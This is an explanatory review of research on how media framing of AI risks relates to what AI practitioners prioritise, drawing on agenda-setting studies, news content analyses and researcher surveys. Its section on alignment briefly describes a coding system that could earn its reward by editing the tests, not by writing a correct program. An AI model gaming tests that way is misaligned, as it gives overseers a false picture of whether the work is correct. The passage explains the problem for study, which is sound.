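# How media framing of AI threats shapes which risks practitioners prioritize

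## Agenda-setting, framing and what counts as a priority

News coverage presents the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through a few recurring frames, such as "killer robots", a "job apocalypse" and "existential risk" (the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control away from it). Since the 1960s, communication scholars have studied how news coverage affects what the public worries about. There is much less evidence on how it affects practitioners, the people who build, study or evaluate AI systems for a living.

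An image-recognition researcher who sees a headline about AI destroying jobs every few days for a year may come to worry more about unemployment, and may say so if surveyed. That doesn't mean she will leave image recognition to study labour markets. Agenda-setting and framing theory, both much older than today's AI, provide tools for distinguishing these possible effects.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the effect in which issues seem more important to an audience when they get more coverage. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested the idea empirically during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also did a content analysis of the newspapers, news magazines and network television news that reached the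 town, systematically sorting the coverage into categories and counting the items in each. The correlation between the emphasis the media gave the main issues and the importance voters gave them was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

Later studies have mostly found weaker links. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 of these studies and reports that the vast majority of comparisons give a correlation of +0.50 or higher.

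The Chapel Hill figure does not establish that media coverage changed voters' priorities. It covers a handful of issues in one town in one month, and it compares the media's ranking of those issues with the pooled answers of all the voters, so it cannot show that any individual voter changed her mind. Editors may also have been covering what their readers already cared about.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, used random assignment to test whether news coverage changes which problems viewers consider important. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to come in over several days and watch what looked like the previous evening's newscast, into which they had spliced real stories from an archive. Thirteen people saw four stories, totalling eighteen minutes, about weaknesses in American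 defence, and fifteen saw none. The first group's ranking of defence among eight national problems rose from sixth to second, while the control group's held steady. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw pollution stories, but extra stories about inflation had no effect. Viewers had scored inflation 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment, which left almost no room for an increase.

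Those groups were tiny, but the effect also appears at scale. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) arranged for news outlets to run stories on chosen policy areas at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the extra social media posts on each area equaled about 62.7% of a normal day's volume.

None of these experiments recruited AI researchers, and there are two reasons to expect different results from them. The first is the inflation finding, since someone who already considers an AI danger the world's gravest problem cannot give it higher priority. The second is what McCombs calls the need for orientation, which is high when a person finds a topic relevant and feels uncertain about it. In a 1970s study he summarises, the correlation between newspapers' and readers' priorities was +0.29 among people with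 a low need for orientation, +0.59 with a moderate need and +0.68 with a high one. Experts reading about their own subject find it highly relevant but are not very uncertain, so the theory implies that their need for orientation is moderate.

Expertise is narrow, though, and an image-recognition researcher probably knows no more about arms control or labour economics than a well-read layperson does. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) makes the point that ordinary citizens rely on the media for their picture of AI because they have little personal experience of it. Most AI practitioners are also laypeople on many AI dangers. If the theory carries over to them, coverage of a danger should influence specialists in that danger less than it influences others in the field.

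### Framing

Agenda-setting is about how much coverage an issue gets, while framing is about which parts of the issue the coverage stresses. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame a subject is to pick out certain aspects of it and make them more salient in a text, meaning that they come to mind more readily and seem more important. The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the wrong and what to do about it. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which treated certain events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

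Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

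An invented AI story shows how this works with the three frames. Suppose a company announces that its AI system has flown a fleet of drones around a warehouse for a week, moving stock, with no human pilot. Three reporters with the same press release could write three different stories:

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer robots | The same software could pick human targets | Armies and arms firms that want it | A machine should not decide who dies | A treaty on autonomous weapons |
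| Job apocalypse | Warehouse staff, then drivers and clerks, lose their work for good | Firms cutting their wage bills | Owners gain and workers pay | Income support, taxes on automation |
| Existential risk | Later systems may act at a scale where nobody can stop them | Developers racing to build what they cannot control | Nobody may gamble with everyone's future | Safety research, limits on development |

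Agenda-setting researchers would count such stories and predict how important AI seems to readers afterwards. Framing researchers would look at which row readers saw. Entman stresses that a frame's omissions matter as much as its contents, and all three rows omit the fact that the drones carry cameras that film the warehouse staff all day.

Scholars disagree about how separate agenda-setting and framing are. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, treat the choice of which aspects of an issue to cover as a "second level" of agenda-setting. They also report the objection that framing works differently, by changing how people interpret an issue rather than how easily they recall it. In one case they describe, a frame seems to have raised an issue's importance. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from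 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate was falling. Public concern correlated with the number of crime stories in Texas newspapers (+0.70), and slightly more strongly with the number that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+0.78). The difference is small, but it suggests that coverage may raise concern more when it presents a danger as a threat to people like the reader.

Entman cautions that salience depends on the reader as well as the text, so finding a frame in the news does not establish that it influenced anybody. This caution applies strongly to expert readers.

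### What the three frames mean

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews other ways of dividing up AI news, including a scheme with four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (roughly, the view that AI development should go faster), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Killer robots, job apocalypse and existential risk deserve separate attention because each points towards a different kind of research.

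"Killer robots" has two meanings that are easily confused. In arms control, it means autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), a report on a United Nations conference, uses the phrase for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In science fiction, and in many headlines that borrow from it, the phrase means machines that turn on people. An autonomous weapon that kills its operator's intended target has worked as designed. The objection to it is legal and moral, and research on it involves the law of war and the design of human control over weapons. A machine that turns on its makers has done something nobody wanted, and research on that kind of failure is a branch of AI safety.

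*Agenda-setting studies in public policy* (Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők, 2026) describes how automated text classification has transformed this field. The confusion affects such measurement, because software that simply searches for "killer robots" will group both kinds of story together.

"Job apocalypse" means mass unemployment caused by AI, in which jobs disappear so widely and quickly that a large share of the people who want work cannot find any. It doesn't cover gradual change, in which some occupations shrink, others grow and most people's daily tasks shift. A report that one bank has replaced 400 clerks with software is therefore a job apocalypse story only if it presents the replacement as the start of widespread job losses, as reporters often do.

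"Existential risk" is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered and still ran their own affairs. A future in which everyone lived comfortably under machines they could never overrule would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died.

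### Alignment and present harms

Alignment is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Developers cannot write most of those aims down precisely, so they train systems on measurable substitutes. For example, a coding system rewarded whenever its program passes the tests can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by editing the tests. Alignment researchers look for training signals that are harder to cheat, study the internal workings of models for signs of unwanted aims, and test how systems act when they seem to be unsupervised. Some people do this work because they fear human extinction and others because they want a product that follows instructions, so a growing number of alignment papers does not by itself mean that fear of extinction is growing.

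Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, privacy loss, fraud and misinformation. The Dutch child benefit scandal is a standard example. The tax authority used a risk-scoring system to look for fraud, and officials pursued thousands of families, many of them with a migrant background, for money they did not owe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to bring the affair to light. Present harms make less obvious headlines than the three frames do, and some of the researchers who study them complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from their work, though others in the field dispute this.

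### Saying and doing

Practitioners' stated priorities are what they say is most worrying or most deserving of work. These can differ from their revealed priorities, which are what they actually do, as seen in their papers, grants, hiring and choice of job. The difference need not be hypocrisy. Someone may sincerely believe that loss of control over AI is the worst danger of the century and keep improving speech recognition because she trained in it and her employer pays for it.

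Surveys and counts of papers and grants are both imperfect measures of what practitioners prioritize. Answering a survey takes little effort, so stated priorities may shift with last week's news and then shift back. Papers and grants take much more work, but they lag by a year or longer, and authors have reasons to describe old work in new words. If a team that has studied software reliability for a decade starts to put "AI safety" in its titles when funders take an interest, a count of papers will show a new priority even though mostly the label has changed.

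### From headlines to research

Put together, these terms give a chain in which each step could fail:

coverage → salience → stated priority → revealed priority

The experiments on television news and social media test the first part of the chain on the general public, but they do not test the last step. Earlier steps can also fail. McCombs recalls that coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky was enormous, yet Americans largely refused to treat the affair as a measure of how well he governed. A researcher can likewise read about killer robots every week, remember all of it and regard it as hype.

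Evidence about behaviour is thinner. McCombs's most suggestive example comes from the University of Pennsylvania, where the dean of admissions said that heavy news coverage of violent crime on campus had contributed to a significant drop in applications, mostly from women, while applications to comparable universities rose. Choosing a university is similar to choosing a research field. But applicants may have been reacting to the crimes themselves as much as to the amount of coverage.

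In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) built an experiment around a single media event. The event changed how important the general public and government policy makers thought the issue was, and policy changed too. However, they concluded that the policy change came from journalists and government staff working together, not from the shift in public opinion.

Media coverage might also change a field's priorities without changing any practitioner's mind. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) is a guide to talking to journalists for researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The reasons it gives for doing so are that it encourages public support for research funding, influences policy and engages students who may become researchers. If headlines lead a funder to open a new programme or students to enter the field, the field's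 priorities, as shown by the research it does, shift.

Researchers have found that topics in the media and topics in scientific journals tend to move together. Media coverage may drive research, but there are two other plausible explanations. Researchers may supply the frames, since journalists writing about AI interview AI researchers and are likely to seek quotes about a danger from scientists who have spent years studying it. Or real events, such as the release of a powerful new model, a drone strike or a round of layoffs, may prompt both coverage and research, in which case the two would rise together even if coverage had no effect on researchers.

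A correlation is not enough to tell these apart. The order of events helps a little, though a paper that appears six months after a wave of coverage may well have been under way before the coverage began. Better evidence would come from random assignment, or from an episode like the Texas one, where coverage and the underlying problem moved in opposite directions and we can see which one people followed.

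## Which AI risks the news covers, and whose voices it carries

Many people who follow AI believe that the press mostly covers doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites the usual evidence, a June 2023 TIME cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY", and describes that year's media as flooded with doomsday scenarios. The belief matters for researchers' priorities because agenda-setting depends on the amount of coverage.

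Content analyses can show whether the belief is true. They measure news coverage, the first step in the chain from headlines to research, but not how practitioners reacted to it.

### Counting harms in six countries

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos counted AI risks directly in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They began with 40 search terms, 31 of them from AI articles in *The New York Times* and nine from reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories about AI failures. In GDELT, an index of online news from around the world, these terms matched 921,057 links to English-language articles. Outlets in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa had published them between January 2022 and October 2024. Most of the links dropped out along the way:

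| Stage | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Links that matched a search term | 921,057 |
| Links to outlets on a list of recognised news organisations | 178,172 |
| Articles whose full text the team could download | 31,252 |
| Articles that report any effect of AI on people or society | 20,935 |
| Articles that report a harmful effect | 12,385 |

Filtering by a list of news organisations removed aggregators and press-release services. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links then blocked access to more than four-fifths of the remaining articles.

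The team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to analyse the rest. The model identified the articles that reported an effect of AI, summarised each harmful effect in a sentence (36,793 in all, about three per article) and assigned each summary to a risk category.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's work on each of these tasks against their own reading. On 300 articles they had labelled by hand, it scored an F1 of 0.82 at spotting reports of an effect. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model applies a label wrongly and when it misses a case. Its summaries were accurate for 48 of 50 articles. At sorting harms into categories, it scored 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled examples, ranging from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for system safety. These are good scores, but the seven categories average only about 43 examples each, so the system safety score is less certain than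 it looks.

The seven categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks from universities, governments and companies. These are the five that the US press covered most:

| Risk category | Examples | Share of US articles | Highest share in the six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Inequality, job losses, environmental damage | 37.3% | South Africa, 44.6% |
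| Malicious use | Cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns | 31.1% | Australia, 38.6% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful output | 20.2% | Israel, 25.9% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable products, loss of control | 20.0% | Israel, 21.4% |
| Misinformation | False answers from chatbots | 19.5% | Australia, 21.9% |

Across the six countries combined, human-computer interaction (which includes overreliance on AI) got the least coverage, at 9.3%, and privacy got the second least. The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several harms.

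The table has no separate row for extinction. Most stories about it fall under system safety, which also includes stories about chatbots that give bad advice, so extinction could account for at most roughly 20.0% of US articles that report some harm. Only about 40% of all the articles the team downloaded reported any harm. If US articles resemble the rest, system safety came up in about 8% of them, and extinction in fewer. The top row doesn't measure the "job apocalypse" frame well either, because it combines job losses with inequality, cultural change and environmental damage.

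The same three researchers gave extinction a separate category in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, which covers 27 countries and draws its categories from the articles themselves. Existential risk ranked fifth of six, behind societal, legal, content safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. The two analyses share a collection method and a period, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Still, if the number of articles alone decided what practitioners worry about, inequality and misuse would rank well ahead of extinction.

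### Left and right

Within the US, coverage differed by outlets' political leaning. Allaham and colleagues sorted their 7,893 US articles using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets from left to right. Outlets on the right reported socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7% of articles, compared with 36.7% on the left and 40.2% at right-of-centre outlets. Outlets on the right covered malicious use most, at 43.1%. Their stories about it often concerned governments or companies that make AI "woke" or use it to silence conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories. On discrimination, the right covered an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, while the left covered the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a mistaken facial recognition match.

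Both sides also covered system safety, but they described different dangers. Left-leaning outlets described products that don't work well enough, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets described AI that might become too powerful, wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation. Counting stories by category puts these under the same subject, but an engineer would see two quite different problems. Making a system more capable might fix an unreliable product, but for people who fear extinction it could increase the danger.

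This contrast rests on quoted examples. The researchers did not count how many safety articles on each side mentioned extinction, and outlets on the right supplied only 5.8% of the US articles, or about 460.

Older evidence on political differences in AI coverage is mixed. As *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* recounts, Brennen (2018) found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins (2023) later found no strong polarisation in UK headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

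The link between the American right and extinction stories may not last. In September 2026, *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column about television news, called the networks' coverage of an AI apocalypse their "latest form of panic" and reported that President Trump had dismissed extinction fears as a "hoax". One column can't establish a trend, but it suggests that the 2022–2024 pattern reflected the politics of those years more than any settled conservative interest in the subject.

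### News and the research literature

The MIT Repository also allows a rough comparison between newsrooms and experts. Malicious use ranks second among the seven categories in the news and third in the documents behind the Repository, 71% of which mention it. Misinformation is more prominent in the news than in those documents, where it ranks last at 46%. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage emphasizes tangible harms to society, whereas researchers also give more weight to technical failures.

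The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a news article usually reports on one event and the few harms that come with it, while a list of AI risks is supposed to be complete. Even the lowest-ranked category therefore appears in nearly half of the lists. This means that only the rankings can be compared, not the percentages, and the rankings for misuse differ by one place.

A mention in a list also doesn't show what anyone works on. A team can list misinformation as a risk and spend its whole budget on something else. The comparison therefore tests neither stated nor revealed priorities. On the question of influence, the difference between the two rankings is at most a reason to doubt that either side simply copies the other.

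### How negative the coverage is

For most of the history of AI news, the tone was fairly positive. Fast and Horvitz (2017) analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits such as better health care, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality*. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) summarise early studies such as Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) on American newspapers and Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) on how the media handle AI ethics. They conclude that coverage before chatbots dwelt far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. When ethical questions did come up, reporters often treated them as practical matters. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found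 "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

More recent studies have found coverage growing more negative, especially in North America. Piper and Pearman examined whether this negativity was specific to AI. They collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The set included 8,924 articles about AI and, for comparison, 4,000 from the same search that were mainly about other topics. Two language models inferred the moral of each story and classed it as positive, neutral or negative.

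North American articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with roughly 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles about other subjects had a higher chance, at 40.8%. Piper and Pearman also found that North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a warning about risk or greed. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after they accounted for the articles' negative tone. This smaller gap is probably real because it appeared in both models' results, although the models' keyword rankings overlapped only modestly.

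American newspapers use much the same negative tone for AI as for other subjects, so an American AI researcher who feels that the press is hostile to her field may mostly be reading ordinary journalism. Negative tone is therefore a poor measure of media pressure on AI.

### Coverage since 2024

Both of these large datasets end in autumn 2024. More recently, Simon reports in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* that AI appeared in about 10% of all stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. With that much coverage, even a minor theme appears often. If extinction came up in only 5% of AI stories, it would still be in one of every 200 news stories.

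The mix of harms has changed as well. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, which groups news reports about the same event into a single incident. The database recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Researchers who sorted the incidents by type with a language model found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while cases involving people's interactions with chatbots, such as delusions, rose. Human-computer interaction had been the least covered category in the six-country study, so that study is a poor guide to today's news on this point. However, the researchers had not fully validated their sorting tool, and an editor of the database says part of the increase comes from journalists paying more attention to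 AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also tracks AI incidents through the news. It reports that incidents have recently received more attention but make up a smaller share of all AI coverage than before.

Other recent studies find little doom in everyday reporting. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, found that their coverage was cautious in tone and dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculative futures. This partly fills a gap in the six-country study, which relied on free articles and so left out much of the paywalled press, including papers that professionals are likely to read. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders rated 47% of a sample of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive, more than they rated negative. Stories about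 companies adopting AI tend to be optimistic, so the Danish result can't be generalized to all AI news.

None of this settles the matter, because article counts measure how often a risk appears but not how prominently. In the six-country study, a front-page story about extinction and a passing mention near the end of a business article each count once. The TIME cover would also count once, although far more people probably remember it than a typical article about bias in hiring software.

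The clearest case is from September 2026, when, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes, a resignation message posted by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set off an online panic. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, with answers such as 10% or 20%. The story reached television within days. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) reports that all three networks' evening newscasts treated it as the top story and that two of them stressed fears of an apocalypse. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the mainstream media, so his description of the tone is partisan, but his report that the story led the news is easier to check and less open to bias.

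A month like that could have more effect on which risks come to mind than years of steady reporting on inequality. At least through 2024, the typical article was not about doom, but people may still remember the coverage as mostly doom.

### Whom journalists quote

Much of the framing of AI comes from the industry that builds it. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* identified the 150 most cited academic AI experts in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, then searched 114 major news outlets for mentions of them between 1980 and September 2019.

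The 16% of experts with ties to industry received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of mentions in the UK and 70% in the US, while more than half of the experts in each country received none. Being highly cited by other academics did not predict coverage. In a statistical model that also accounted for career length, field and gender, scholars with industry ties received an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as others in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US. The researchers warn that these multiples are very uncertain, which is unsurprising given that a dozen people account for most of the mentions.

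In the same group's earlier study of British AI coverage, 33% of sources came from industry and 17% from universities.

Interviews with journalists help explain the pattern. Companies have large press offices, and one reporter received at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Reporters on tight deadlines go back to people who give quick, usable quotes. Some admitted to reworking quotes from other outlets' stories, so one remark by one scientist can appear in many articles. Coverage of a danger can therefore grow without more experts worrying about it.

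These figures end before ChatGPT's release, but a later study also found coverage concentrated on a few people. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-measurement firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13%. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic presents itself as more cautious than its rivals, had 4%.

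Industry sources do not always make AI news more positive. *Disappointment or hype?* found a more positive tone when only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. But in September 2026, the warnings came from the industry. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) opens with the industry's most powerful executives warning of a grave threat and calling for a slowdown.

This makes it hard to tell whether coverage influences researchers. If a 2027 survey found many more AI researchers worried about extinction than a 2025 survey had, news coverage might not be the cause, because the story started with practitioners and the rest of the field may have become worried through colleagues.

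A third possibility lies between these two. A researcher in a university robotics group may never meet anyone from a leading AI company, and may learn what people there fear from the news. Coverage would then change her priorities by carrying the views of a small, unusual group of well-connected practitioners to the rest of the profession. The concentration the Reuters Institute found makes this plausible. To test it, researchers would need to know where practitioners get their information as well as what they believe.

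The Reuters Institute researchers point out that companies hire prominent academics, so fame may lead to an industry job as well as result from one. Coverage that helps a scientist get a company job would then change what that scientist works on.

### Complaints, and the case for the press

Researchers have complained about AI coverage for years but disagree about what is wrong with it. Some object to hype. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has asked why news organisations inflate AI's prospects during each boom without checking what they wrote decades earlier. Kate Devlin of King's College London told the Reuters Institute that she speaks in public partly to correct misperceptions of AI. The Institute's article on hype praises some reporters but also finds "plenty of sensationalist coverage" of killer robots and existential risk.

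Others object to the choice of experts. Torres, one of the most prolific authors on existential risk, is a former member of the movements that developed the idea. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres complains that journalists keep giving a platform to people from those movements, while few journalists know much about the worldview behind the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

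In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argues that the companies talked the press into doomsday stories that had little to do with reality. The sourcing figures show that companies have the access to do this, but they can't prove motive. Against his view, much of the September coverage began with a researcher leaving a company, which is an unlikely way for a company to seek publicity.

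Complaints of this kind are also weak evidence about the press as a whole, because critics write about the stories that annoyed them and rarely about sensible ones. University of Manchester researchers found in *Less hype, more drama* that three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. The researchers still caution against dismissing the coverage as hype, because it also reflects real struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens.

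The best argument for the press is that journalists found several harms before the field dealt with them. Besides the Dutch child benefit scandal, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* cites Julia Angwin and colleagues' investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the same review, scholars took "algorithmic accountability", the demand that organisations answer for what their algorithms do, from news investigations. Reporters can investigate problems that a company's own researchers have little incentive to examine, and they can talk to the people a system has hurt.

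Journalism also influences research more directly, by supplying data. The AI Incident Database consists largely of news reports, and the OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Researchers use such collections to look for patterns in AI failures, so journalists' decisions about what to cover affect the data even if the coverage doesn't change researchers' views.

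The data have gaps as a result. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. Scams often enter the record with the platform's name but not the name of the tool that produced them, and more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Simon Mylius, who works on the sorting tool, says that privacy loss and the erosion of rights add up to serious harm but are harder to notice in any single incident. A researcher who chooses problems from these databases will find many deepfake scams and far fewer slow harms, which reporters have had little reason to cover.

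## What AI researchers say worries them

Two survey figures give opposite impressions of how worried AI researchers are about human extinction. When a team in London asked thousands of them to name their biggest worry about AI, about 3% named extinction. When a group in California asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something comparable, the median answer was 5%, meaning that at least half of the researchers gave that figure or higher. Taken alone, the first figure makes the field seem unconcerned and the second makes it seem frightened.

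Both surveys measure stated priorities, the third step in the chain from headlines to research. Because each was taken at a single point in time, they can't show that coverage caused researchers' worries. But any account of how the press affects researchers has to be consistent with their answers.

### One question, 3,718 answers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the public debate about AI represents the people who work on it. The team, at University College London, gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers between January 2020 and February 2024 in the AI sections of arXiv, a website where researchers share work before journals review it. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The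 team analysed 4,260 of the finished responses.

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people it emailed. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and everyone had to answer in English, so the results are less informative about company researchers and scientists who publish in other languages.

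The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. The team debated the list, then coded all the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Ananya Karanam did most of the coding, and she acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

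These are the most common worries, with a few of the rarer ones that matter for the three news frames:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm, for instance by criminals) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
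| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth. Of the three frames, the job apocalypse appears most clearly, although the jobs category also includes milder worries about work. One respondent feared "massive unemployment, as this time there may be no way out", which resembles a headline. The team listed no separate category for autonomous weapons, but some of that worry probably falls under malicious use, where one respondent named "armed forces" among those whose use of AI was troubling.

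The same respondent added that the worry was not about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. The killer-robot story came to mind, but it was not this person's priority. If a survey had counted only mentions, this answer would have been taken as evidence that the media frame had shaped the respondent's priorities.

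Other respondents worried most about how people talk about AI. Hype and public misunderstanding each drew more answers than existential risk did. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". If media coverage influenced these researchers, it did so by annoying them, which agenda-setting theory doesn't predict.

Researchers' worries also varied with their expectations about the technology. Among respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%). The comparison can't show which belief came first, but it suggests that news coverage could change a researcher's worries by convincing her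 that AGI is coming, even if the coverage never mentions extinction.

### What the 3% leaves out

The team reported in its abstract that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks, although these risks are prominent in media and policy. Karanam called the results a "clear corrective to the media hype". How well the 3% figure supports that description depends on how the team coded its data.

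An invented answer might read, "We will build a superintelligence, fail to control it, and it will kill us all." A coder could put that under advanced AI, alignment and control, and existential risk, so one person would add to three rows of the table. A second invented answer, "We'll hand over one decision after another until we can't take them back", probably belongs under disempowerment alone, though a permanent loss of control also counts as existential. A real answer, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", went under unspecified safety. Its writer may have meant extinction or something much smaller, and no coder could tell which.

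Five categories cover ground close to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). They add up to 12.0%, or about 446 of the 3,718 answers, but the true share would be that high only if no answer fell into more than one of the five. It could be as low as 4.0%, or about 149 answers, if every one of these answers fell into three of the five. The shares for all the categories in the survey add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories. That is far less overlap than the 4.0% figure requires, so the true share is probably well above it.

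Not everyone in the five categories fears catastrophe. An alignment worry can be as modest as a product ignoring instructions, and one answer under advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Karanam acknowledges part of this, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

The word "only" can also mislead, because the answers were split among 51 categories and every share is small. Malicious use, the most common worry, reached 10.6%, so one could equally say that "only 11%" of AI researchers worry most about it. It is fairer to say that in the summer of 2024 few AI researchers named extinction as their top worry without prompting, and that no other danger came close to a consensus either.

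The contrast with the media is also weaker than it looks. The typical news article about AI wasn't about extinction either, so researchers' main worries, which are misuse, misinformation and jobs, differ only from the stories people remember. The 3% figure is equally consistent with researchers ignoring the press and with researchers absorbing its everyday coverage.

### Asking for a probability

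The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. In October 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences and one leading AI journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people did.

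Everyone who finished the survey answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. In one, they estimated how likely various long-run outcomes of advanced AI were, including "extremely bad" ones such as human extinction. In the other, they estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of this second question, chosen at random. One gave no date or mechanism, one specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI, and one set a limit of 100 years.

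The median answer to the plain version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question. Some respondents gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction.

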